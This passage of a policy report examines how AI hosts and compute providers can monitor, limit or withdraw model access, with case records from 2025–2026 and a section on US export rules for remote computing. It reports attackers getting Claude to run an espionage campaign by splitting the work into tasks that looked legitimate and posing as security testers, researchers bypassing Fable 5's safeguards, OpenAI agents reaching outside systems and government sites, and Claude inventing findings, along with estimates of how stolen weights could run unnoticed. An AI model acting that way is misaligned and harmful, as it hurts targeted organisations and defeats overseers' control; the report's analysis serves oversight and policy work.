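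Ansari also assessed each mechanism against different opponents. Thirteen were adequate against a user with few resources, six against a user with moderate resources and three against a user with the resources of a state. None was adequate against a state that runs the model itself, though three offered partial protection: confidential inference, cryptographic signatures on an agent's actions, and rate limits.

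The last result follows because a government with its own data centre doesn't have to keep another company's filters on or report its token counts honestly. Ansari gives rate limits partial credit, reasoning that a state would still have to go through a commercial platform to operate at commercial scale. Even that seems generous, because a state that wants a model for its own spies or soldiers doesn't need customers.

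Someone who can retrain a model can also train it to stop refusing harmful requests. A separate filter or an account suspension may still work, but only if someone else runs the machine.

### Getting more out of the same model

Many safety rules focus on testing a model before its release. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue that this approach becomes less effective as more of an AI system's ability comes from sources other than the model. They point to extra computing during inference, added tools and software, and restricted assets such as classified data.

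Extra computing can make up for a smaller model, at least on some tasks. Qwen3-4B, which has only 4 billion weights, matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini by using a technique that combines a model's own attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

A dangerous project that needs a lot of inference might attract a cloud company's attention, which could help hosts control it. But a model with 4 billion weights fits easily on a gaming card, where its owner can run it for weeks without a host.

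Goemans and colleagues consider three ways for cloud companies to look for misuse, and have doubts about each. Identity checks may conflict with privacy rules. Reading content may be illegal and unprofitable on the scale required. Unusual patterns of computing might reveal a search for software vulnerabilities, but only if the search uses far more inference than ordinary customers do.

A compute provider may not be able to pick out a customer running a thousand software agents by the number of servers it rents. If each agent receives 20 tokens a second, together they need 20,000 tokens a second. In the SGLang team's test on H100s, each server that generated replies produced slightly more than that. Agents with long working histories would need several such servers, plus others to process their prompts, but many legitimate businesses rent that many.

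The authors think the methods work best together. If a filter detects suspicious content while a customer's use suddenly rises, the company could inspect a few specific logs, unless it knows the customer does such work legitimately. An API host could do this today. A company that only rents out machines cannot see the content, so it would have only the customer's identity and pattern of use.

### The hardware that a stolen model needs

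Someone who steals a closed model's weights still needs machines to run it. The table shows how many machines it takes to run a model with a trillion weights, the low end of what reports suggest for the largest models.

| Precision | Size of a trillion-weight model | H100s needed for the weights | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2 TB | 25 | 4 |
| 8 bits | 1 TB | 13 | 2 |
| 4 bits | 0.5 TB | 7 | 1 |

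No laptop or single gaming card can hold such a model, but two servers can hold it at 8 bits. They would cost about $330,000 a year to rent at the March 2026 contract price and draw around 20 kW. A thief willing to accept slow replies and some loss of quality could run the model at 4 bits on a workstation costing about $20,000.

One copy of the weights can also serve many conversations at once. The two servers would have 280 GB left for KV caches, enough for about 200 conversations of 20,000 tokens each if the model's cache were as compact as DeepSeek-V3's. At 75% of peak memory bandwidth, the model would generate roughly 30 tokens a second for each conversation, not counting delays from communication between the chips. A criminal group with two servers could therefore run the equivalent of 200 assistants around the clock.

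Offering the stolen model to the public on OpenAI's scale would take more than 6,000 servers, even with DeepSeek's efficiency, and the thief would have to advertise. Large hosts could probably prevent that, but they could not be confident of preventing private use on two servers, particularly if the thief owned them.

Stopping the weights from leaving is therefore safer. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a connection to the outside that can carry only text. They propose it mainly to stop chips in different places from training a model together, but a slow connection would also hinder theft. Erdil's efficient setup for DeepSeek-V3 produces about 115 KB of text a second. A connection limited to that rate would take 68 days to send the model's 671 GB of weights. A real service would need some spare capacity for peaks in demand, which would shorten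 that time, and a slow connection wouldn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

### Agreements between rival states

Scher and Thiergart ask how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. They assume that both governments badly want an agreement but that either might cheat. Many possible agreements would require the parties to monitor inference. Scher and Thiergart consider this difficult because inspectors would have to know about every copy of a model. One promising approach is to secure the weights inside a known data centre and watch it closely.

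The study proposes tracking chips from the factory onwards to find the machines, since hidden data centres may be hard to detect. Most of the technical methods it examines need years of development, but inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. The study repeatedly makes the point that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready.

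Small gaps in the chip count matter more for inference than for training. If inspectors lost track of 0.1% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025, the missing 20,000 would fill 2,500 eight-chip servers. That is too few to train a leading model quickly, but more than ten times as many servers as DeepSeek used on average to serve the public in February 2025. Counting chips can therefore limit how widely a state uses a forbidden model in secret, but can hardly guarantee that the state isn't using one at all.

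### Privacy

People tell chatbots about their health, their work and their marriages, so anyone who monitors prompts learns a lot about them. Ansari compares this monitoring to communications surveillance and thinks it raises harder legal questions than monitoring bank transfers does.

Heim and colleagues reply that their scheme would cover only a few companies with very large workloads, and would mainly use data that providers already collect. That is a good answer for training, but it doesn't help much with inference, where the text comes from millions of individuals and dangerous requests can be small.

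Automatic filters that keep only suspicious conversations would intrude less than storing everything, but they would still scan everyone's messages, and investigators would see some innocent people's conversations. A government that wants control over content cannot avoid this intrusion. If it only wants to cut off known criminals, identity and billing records may be enough.

### Open weights

Open weights contradict the fifth premise, and a private copy has no host to monitor it or cut it off. Ansari therefore sees control over chips as the only fallback.

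Supporters of control through hosts can answer that the best open models were four to six months behind the best closed ones in early 2026, and that models small enough for a gaming card were about a year behind. Controls on closed models could delay access to a new ability for that long, giving defenders time to repair vulnerable software. The delay would have to start again with each new ability, and would be shorter where extra inference lets a weaker model catch up.

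Hosts also retain some influence over open models, because most people do not own a machine that can run the largest ones. A host can refuse to offer a model or filter its output. These measures work against casual misuse, but not against someone prepared to spend $20,000 on a workstation.

### Moving abroad

Strict rules in one country may drive customers to providers in another. Egan and Heim admit that this could weaken American cloud companies and leave the US government with less oversight than before. Some governments might use lax rules to attract AI companies, as Ireland used low taxes to attract multinationals.

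In response, Heim and colleagues suggest supplying advanced chips only to countries that enforce similar rules. Their model is the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets standards against money laundering and publicly lists countries that fail to meet them. This approach would give the United States and its allies considerable influence while they control the production of advanced chips. It would also encourage other countries to build their own chips.

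A group with two servers can move more easily than a company with hundreds of thousands of chips, because few places have enough power for that many. Ordinary chat works well even when the servers are on another continent, and Egan and Heim cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide have more than 10 MW of power, enough to run the two servers hundreds of times over. The group would only need to find a provider willing to rent it spare chips, though it might not have found one during the 2026 shortage.

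### Power for a few firms and states

A system that lets hosts cut off criminals also lets them cut off competitors, journalists or whole countries. The companies with the most chips would gain a legal reason to examine their customers' businesses, including those of customers that compete with them.

Governments could abuse the system too, and foreign customers have reason to worry about both China and the United States. Heim and colleagues note that China's National Intelligence Law requires companies to assist the intelligence services, and that the US government used its foreign intelligence powers in 2022 to gain access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts.

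The authors propose that providers keep most records to themselves and report only suspected violations, that customers be able to appeal, and that rules keep providers independent of the developers they supply. Confidential computing would protect customers further, since a company cannot hand over text it cannot read, but it would also remove much of the information hosts could use to detect misuse.

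Building on the Oxford census of cloud regions, Ansari argues more optimistically that most countries can hope to enforce only rules on using models. But a country can more easily order a foreign company to stop a service than to continue it, so one that depends on foreign hosts has more power to ban a model than to keep it available.

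## Case records: how hosts have monitored, limited and withdrawn access

Between September 2025 and December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI banned spies and resellers, refused customers because of who owned them, and withdrew models or announced that they would. Both companies sell access to closed models, so they can see and stop more than a company that only rents out machines. Their statements and press coverage give some idea of how well a host can recognise unwanted uses and what it can do about them.

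### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming assistant, to break into computer networks. Two months later it published its findings in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributing the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

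The group's software gave Claude a series of small tasks that each looked legitimate. The group's operators claimed to work for security companies that were testing defences. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it worked for 1 to 4 hours, while the operators spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step.

Anthropic could reconstruct much of this because it ran Claude and had the prompts and replies. Requests sometimes came at several operations per second, which indicated that Claude was working largely on its own. Claude also received far more data than it produced in text, which suggested that it was sorting through stolen files rather than writing explanations for a human reader.

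The investigation took ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long the group went unnoticed. Even ten days is long compared with the speed of the attacks. In another of Anthropic's examples, Claude needed two to six hours to copy and sort the contents of a database. An account that stayed open for all ten days could have done that at least 40 times.

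The bans ended the group's use of those accounts, but they could not recover stolen data or close its routes into victims' networks. Anthropic found signs that the group had handed lasting access to other teams. Only the victims could cut off that access, so warning them may have mattered as much as banning the accounts.

The group also kept its own software, which mostly coordinated freely available security tools. The group could presumably have connected that software to another model, perhaps one of the open-weight models that were only months behind the best closed ones on general benchmarks. Anthropic sees only the use of Claude, so it could not have known whether the group switched.

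Anthropic should not be credited with saving the 25 or so targets where it confirmed no intrusion. Some of those attacks may have failed because the targets had good defences, or because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work.

### Mass querying to copy a model

Developers often train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a method called distillation. This is a normal way to make a cheaper version of one's own model, but a competitor can use it to copy someone else's. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

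| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What the prompts were meant to extract | Evidence cited by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by software agents, use of tools | Request metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched MiniMax's public product plans |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
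| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, harmless versions of politically sensitive questions | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, metadata that led to individual researchers |

None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

The volume of requests would not have revealed these campaigns. The average account had about 690 exchanges with Claude, or fewer than eight a day if the campaigns lasted three months (Anthropic does not give their length). The total was also small for a large host. At 2,000 tokens per exchange, all three campaigns together would have used about 33 billion tokens, which OpenAI handles in just over two minutes at the rate Choi and colleagues report.

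Anthropic therefore had to look for patterns across accounts. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, a request that thousands of honest customers might also make. But hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability. A host can notice this only by comparing the content of many customers' prompts. Billing records can help, as shared payment methods did in DeepSeek's case, but they would not have shown what the accounts were for.

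The developers reached Claude through commercial resellers that run large networks of accounts, some with Anthropic and some on other companies' cloud platforms. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the reseller opened another. A ban therefore did little to hinder the reseller unless the host could find the rest of the network.

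Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign to collect training data from Claude before MiniMax had released the model it was training. This gave Anthropic a rare chance to watch a campaign in progress, but every exchange it watched also gave MiniMax more data. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved almost half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Once a competitor has the answers, the host can't take them back. If the competitor trains a model on them and publishes the weights, some of the closed model's abilities become available to people no host can cut off. It is hard to say how much of Claude's ability has spread this way. Anthropic believes that progress at these companies depends "in significant part" on American models. The number of exchanges is weak evidence for that, especially in DeepSeek's case, because it doesn't show how much the answers improved the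 models trained on them. Anthropic competes with all three companies, and in the same statement it used the campaigns to argue for stricter limits on China's access to chips.

Anthropic responded with better detection and began sharing warning signs with other developers and cloud companies. It also tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which the resellers had exploited most. Genuine students and small companies now face the tighter checks too. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of using 25,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude, according to Azumo's *OpenAI Designs Silicon, SpaceX Sells $27B in Compute, Anthropic Writes Congress*. If the accusation is right, large campaigns remained possible despite the new measures, though the measures may have made them easier to discover.

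### Refusing customers because of who they are

All of these campaigns broke an existing Anthropic rule. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or, since 2025, to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, and gives national security as the reason. A Chinese-owned company in Singapore therefore cannot become a customer, even for routine office work.

A host can check a customer's country from its payment details and internet address, although both can mislead. Ownership is harder to establish because a company may be owned through several others. The host would need the kind of ownership records that Egan and Heim want compute providers to collect from their largest customers. Without them, the rule mostly affects companies that answer honestly, while a company willing to lie can try a reseller. The honest companies lose Claude but can use open-weight models, if necessary on advanced chips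 they rent abroad.

GTG-1002 also got around the restriction on China, at least for a time. Anthropic does not explain how the group obtained its accounts.

A developer can avoid many of these difficulties by choosing its customers. When Anthropic released two new models on 9 June 2026, it gave Claude Mythos 5 only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Everyone else could use Claude Fable 5, which is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic can offer one model on two sets of terms because it controls the machines and the filters around the model.

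A developer can feasibly select dozens of organisations as customers, but this leaves out defenders it does not know or has no time to check. A small hospital's security team may need help finding vulnerabilities as much as a large bank's does. OpenAI has a similar arrangement, the Cyber Partner Program, which Azumo says lets security companies use OpenAI's defensive tools. OpenAI also withheld its most advanced model, Astra, from some developers and businesses at first, and was still widening access in December.

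Hosting can also let a developer limit what a powerful customer does. OpenAI has a military contract that forbids using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The company argues that it can enforce these limits better because the models run in the cloud, it controls the safety systems, and its own security-cleared staff take part. This is reasonable, since a military that held the weights could remove the safeguards itself. But OpenAI's statement gives no example of the company refusing a military request.

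### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to the company statement that Willison (2026) quoted the next day. The government cited national security in its letter but did not explain the specific concern.

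The government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to both models, effective immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it decided that it could comply only by switching them off for everyone, which it did that same day. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, attributes the order to the Department of Commerce. According to the notice that Willison reproduced, the department also lifted the order.

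Anthropic later said the government had been worried because researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main hosts, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic argued that this had not given anyone a new ability. In its tests, weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it named, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. It also reports that CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong. If that is accurate, the government's own experts shared at least part of Anthropic's view. The public account of the government's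 reasoning still comes mainly from Anthropic, which the government had restricted.

The controls lasted 18 days, until 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July, which is why McCann counts 19 days. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft waited longer. A group of US organisations could return to Mythos 5 earlier, after the government approved this on 26 June. Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners, including foreign ones, when the controls ended.

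During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small model that checks requests and replies, to block the method Amazon had found. Anthropic says the classifier blocks this method more than 99% of the time. The classifier also rejects more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the product customers got back was somewhat more restrictive than before. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user.

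Under separate new price terms, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, and after that had to buy credits to use it. Anthropic does not present these terms as a safety measure or a government requirement.

Customers had no warning, but the model was only three days old, so few can have come to depend on it. Anthropic's other models continued to work. The same order would have done far more damage against a model that businesses had built into their software a year earlier. Anthropic had to withdraw the model everywhere, so buying Claude through several cloud companies would not have protected those businesses, and a customer preparing for a similar order needs a second model.

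The episode also revealed a weakness in a host's control, because Anthropic could shut out everyone within hours but could not shut out only the people named in the order. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. If developers collect passports when people sign up, the next order could affect fewer customers, but the developers would then hold sensitive records about millions of people, and anyone without acceptable papers could lose access permanently.

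### OpenAI's plan to leave Cursor

Cursor is a programming tool that lets users choose among models from several developers. SpaceX bought it for $60 billion in August 2026. On 28 August OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would not provide new ones in the meantime. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel within a limited period after a change of owner. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (OpenAI, 2026) says the 76-day notice period was the longest possible.

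OpenAI said it made the decision because it could not trust SpaceX, Cursor's new owner, to follow its terms of service. It pointed out that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Elon Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI are now part of SpaceX. OpenAI added that its upcoming model, Astra, gave it a greater responsibility to ensure that customers followed the rules. It did not claim to have observed any misuse by Cursor.

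OpenAI also had commercial reasons to leave. It sells a competing programming tool, Codex, and IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) described the decision as using model access as a competitive weapon. Relations between the two companies were bad for other reasons too. Musk had sued OpenAI for $150 billion and lost because a jury found that he had filed too late.

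IDC explains that programmers could still have used OpenAI's existing models in Cursor by entering their own API keys, the codes that identify a customer, and buying access directly from OpenAI. But they would have lost the convenience of a single subscription and a ready-made list of models.

The cut-off never took place. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that OpenAI extended Cursor's access on 12 November without setting a new end date. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement covering the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. By then SpaceX had renamed the product Grok Build. The agreement strengthens protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The mention of outputs suggests that OpenAI may have worried that SpaceX would train its own models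 on them.

Neither company disclosed the price or described the protections in detail, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's concerns were resolved or whether SpaceX offered enough money. Clubic repeats two unconfirmed guesses from the technology site TechCrunch, that OpenAI wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public and that SpaceX hoped to win OpenAI as a data-centre customer.

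Cursor's users therefore never lost the models they already had, but for three months they didn't know whether they would. Some companies may have switched tools during that time. A threat to withdraw a model can influence customers and competitors even if the developer never carries it out.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 under a government order, but OpenAI paused some of its own work voluntarily. Developers' own agents reached outside systems several times in 2026, which shows that hosting a model does not by itself contain it. After one such incident on 20 September, OpenAI stopped the training run involved. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any inference involving tool use by them, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

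Tools let a model act, for example by searching the web or running code. A host can withdraw a dangerous function by disabling tools while still letting the model answer questions. OpenAI set two conditions for ending the pause: confirming that it had fixed the fault and completing further security tests.

This case has the most exact timings of any. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about 15 minutes after the agent reached the outside service, and a person began investigating three minutes later. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, OpenAI stopped the run only after about two and a half hours. Most of the delay came after a person knew about the problem. OpenAI has since revised its procedures for intervening.

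The pause was a safety decision that delayed OpenAI's research. Its effect on customers is less clear, because the published wording doesn't list the models covered. Mediafax describes plans to resume research, and OpenAI will not put the model involved back into training. This suggests the pause mainly affected models the public could not yet use.

This was also OpenAI's second pause in three months, as KQED notes in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. In August, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company had stopped part of its training after a similar incident in July. OpenAI itself decided when each pause began and ended and what it covered. A customer or government that relies on such pauses has to trust the company to pause again when it has more to lose by doing so.

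### What a developer cannot do with published weights

Anthropic could not have suspended Fable 5 in the same way if it had published the weights. Thousands of people could have downloaded copies in the three days between the release and the order, and Anthropic could not have recalled them.

The repair would also have been harder with an open-weight model. Anthropic added its new classifier to a service that all its customers had to use. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version or a better filter, but each person who runs the model decides whether to install it, and someone who wants to misuse the model has no reason to do so.

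If people have the weights of Kimi K2.7, as they do for the previous version, K2.6, an American order against a closed model could not stop them from producing the demonstration that had caused the alarm. This applies only to abilities that open models already have. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and nearly all human experts, so restricting access to it might still help until open models catch up.

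A business that ran an open-weight model on its own machines was not at risk from the order of 12 June or Cursor's change of owner, though it might have had to accept a weaker model.

### Gaps in the record

Most of what is known about these cases comes from the companies that made the decisions, and they choose which incidents to publish and when. A report about a foiled spy campaign is good publicity for a company that markets itself as careful, and outsiders have not been able to check the logs behind it. Anthropic does have a reason to publish some embarrassing details, such as Claude's part in successful intrusions, because other companies can use them to defend themselves. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says in these reports how many customers it banned by mistake.

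The number of known cases is a poor measure of misuse. A public catalogue of computer threats lists 37 GTG codes for Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report. An increase in such cases could mean more misuse, better detection or more willingness to publish. Every count misses undetected misuse, and a group that sends a few careful requests is harder to notice than one that sends several per second.

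A host may overlook incidents even when it has the records. According to Mediafax, OpenAI did not find an incident from 18 June until 11 August, when reviewing its models' activity, and it told the affected government on 10 September. The incident involved OpenAI's own agents, which should be easier for it to review than the activity of millions of customers.

Resellers add to the uncertainty, because a banned customer may already have another account with a different host. In some of the copying campaigns, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms, which helped Anthropic identify them. Without such cooperation, a host that closes an account usually cannot confirm that the customer has stopped.

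## Laws and export rules that treat remote computing as a point of control

Anthropic and OpenAI could act as they did because they ran their own models. A company that only rents out machines knows far less about what its customers do. For most of the history of cloud computing, US export law did not require such companies to find out what their customers were doing. In November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips in foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

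### Why renting out a chip did not count as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These cover goods, software and technology that leave the United States, as well as many foreign products based on US technology. In a January 2009 opinion on cloud computing, BIS wrote that the "service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", as quoted in the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology.

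BIS confirmed this position in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It similarly held that a foreigner's use of software hosted on a US server was not an export, provided that the user could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

The opinion mattered little for China until the United States restricted sales of AI chips in October 2022. A year later, BIS (2023) issued a rule tightening the restrictions. From 17 November 2023, a supplier also needed a licence to export advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) repeated this requirement in May 2026.

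A Chinese company therefore could not lawfully buy H100s for an office in Malaysia, but it seemed free to rent them from a Malaysian data centre. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as a result, and how companies built data centres there to sell computing power to China. Smugglers probably took some of the chips into China too, but renting was easier and looked legal. Renting also worked well for chat, which doesn't need nearby servers.

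### Attempts to control rented computing

In January 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed identity checks for the foreign customers of US cloud companies, much like the checks that Egan and Heim had recommended. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal would mainly have given the government information, and its reporting duty did not cover inference. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI part of the proposal in January 2025.

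A week before that, BIS had announced a much broader system in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, but exempted 18 allies and limited how many chips most other countries could receive. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), small buyers could receive up to 26.9 million units of Total Processing Performance (TPP) a year without a licence. TPP is the US government's measure of a chip's computing power, and 26.9 million is equivalent to about 1,700 H100s. Large cloud companies could get a general authorisation if they kept at least 75% of their advanced chips in the United States and allied countries.

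The AI Diffusion Rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, so the government would have had a say over both the chips and the model a host needs.

BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, it announced that it would withdraw the rule. It also warned that supplying a data centre that trained models for Chinese companies could be a sign of prohibited military-intelligence or weapons use, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports. BIS did not mention running a finished model for Chinese customers in that warning.

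In January 2026 the US government agreed to consider applications to sell some advanced chips to China case by case, with BIS reviewing them under conditions published in the Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal. A supplier may ship no more than half as many units of a product to China and Macau as it ships to customers for use in the United States. An independent laboratory must test every shipment. A licence also requires the buyer to check its own customers, to keep barred parties from using the chips remotely, and the applicant to list remote users in China and other restricted countries.

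The same month, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would add remote access to the activities that BIS can control under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS had argued for the bill, according to WilmerHale. The bill had not become law by 18 November 2026. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 and lapsed when that Congress ended. The current bill will lapse too unless Congress passes it by early January 2027.

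### The rental cases

The best-documented case was apparently legal at the time. In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, had bought 32 of Nvidia's GB200 racks, containing about 2,300 chips, for roughly $100 million. INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company, rented the racks, which were housed in a Jakarta data centre. The newspaper described the arrangement as a way around the export rules that did not breach them. INF Tech denied doing military research.

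Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore that began as part of a Chinese gaming business. In October 2025 the *New York Times* reported that it had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's products and that US officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies evade export controls. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that chips had been diverted. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), repeating a TechCrunch report, adds that the government wanted to put Megaspeed on a list of restricted companies, though neither that plan nor the investigation is a finding of guilt.

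Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, faces allegations about its use of chips in Thailand. As with Megaspeed, the exact accusation matters, because moving chips into China without a licence was illegal throughout this period, whereas renting them in a third country seemed permissible. Inspectors can look for missing chips, but they would find nothing wrong in a data centre like the one in Jakarta, where every chip was in place.

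### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS released its new rule on 15 November 2026 and filed it for public inspection the next day, which is why accounts give different dates. It took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register published it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It is an "interim final" rule, which applies while the public can still comment; comments close on 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) says in its press release that the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. It adds that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

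The restrictions apply to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. They also cover any company whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places, so a Chinese group cannot avoid them by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to such companies. BIS decides on applications case by case. The requirement also applies to chips that are already abroad, because BIS treats a change to a restricted use as a new transfer. If a Japanese data centre bought 2,000 H100s for a carmaker and later rented them all to a Chinese company, the operator would need a US licence even though no chip had moved. US companies that operate data centres abroad are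 not exempt, and the rule still applies if a manufacturer builds the US chips into a foreign server.

#### The knowledge test

Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. The supplier must ask how the data centre checks its customers, including whether restricted companies own or control them. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a restricted use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Suppliers that ship without a licence must also warn the recipient that a later change of use may require one.

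The duty extends to the customer's customers. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a licence may be necessary if the data centre rents machines to an unrestricted company that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. The second condition comes closest to covering ordinary inference, because a host in Singapore that sells API access to businesses in Shanghai might be "providing" models to them even if they never rent a machine.

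#### Linked data centres

The 12 million TPP can be in one data centre or spread over several linked ones. Data centres count as linked if networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data "as a unified whole", in the wording Legal 500 quotes. An operator therefore cannot stay below the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's machines between two buildings and running them as one system.

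#### The 90-day period

Data centres that already served restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive under the old rules. Data centres that miss the deadline may "face future export restrictions", a phrase that does not specify the penalty. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition such a licence would lift.

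#### Recommender systems

Computing power used exclusively for a "commercial recommender system" does not require a licence, but the supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS. The system may only rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, as online shops and social networks do, and may not generate new content. A Chinese-owned video app could rent thousands of chips abroad without a licence to choose which clips people see, but not to run a chatbot. The same accelerators can do both jobs, and a company that rents out machines normally cannot see which programs run on them.

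#### Five countries with extra restrictions

BIS also requires a licence to send advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, however the chips will be used, because it sees a high risk that they will end up with restricted companies. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States don't need this licence, but their suppliers must file monthly reports. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the reports list the companies involved and their parents, the destination, and the type, number and TPP of the chips.

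Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions among certain approved companies. Other summaries name only the five. The difference may come from how the summaries group the rule's provisions, since Morrison Foerster reports that the rule also restores older licence requirements for a wider group of countries.

BIS formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on exports of closed model weights. The November 2026 rule focuses on the machines. Other provisions make it harder for chip factories to produce advanced chips for designers that BIS has not approved.

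### Converting the threshold into chips and users

The legal definition of TPP is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second, that the chip can perform at its theoretical peak. Manufacturers usually count each of these as two operations, which explains the 2. If a chip can work at several precisions, the highest result counts, and gains from skipping zeros do not.

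An H100 can perform about 494.75 trillion multiply-and-add operations a second at 16 bits. Its TPP is therefore

2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832.

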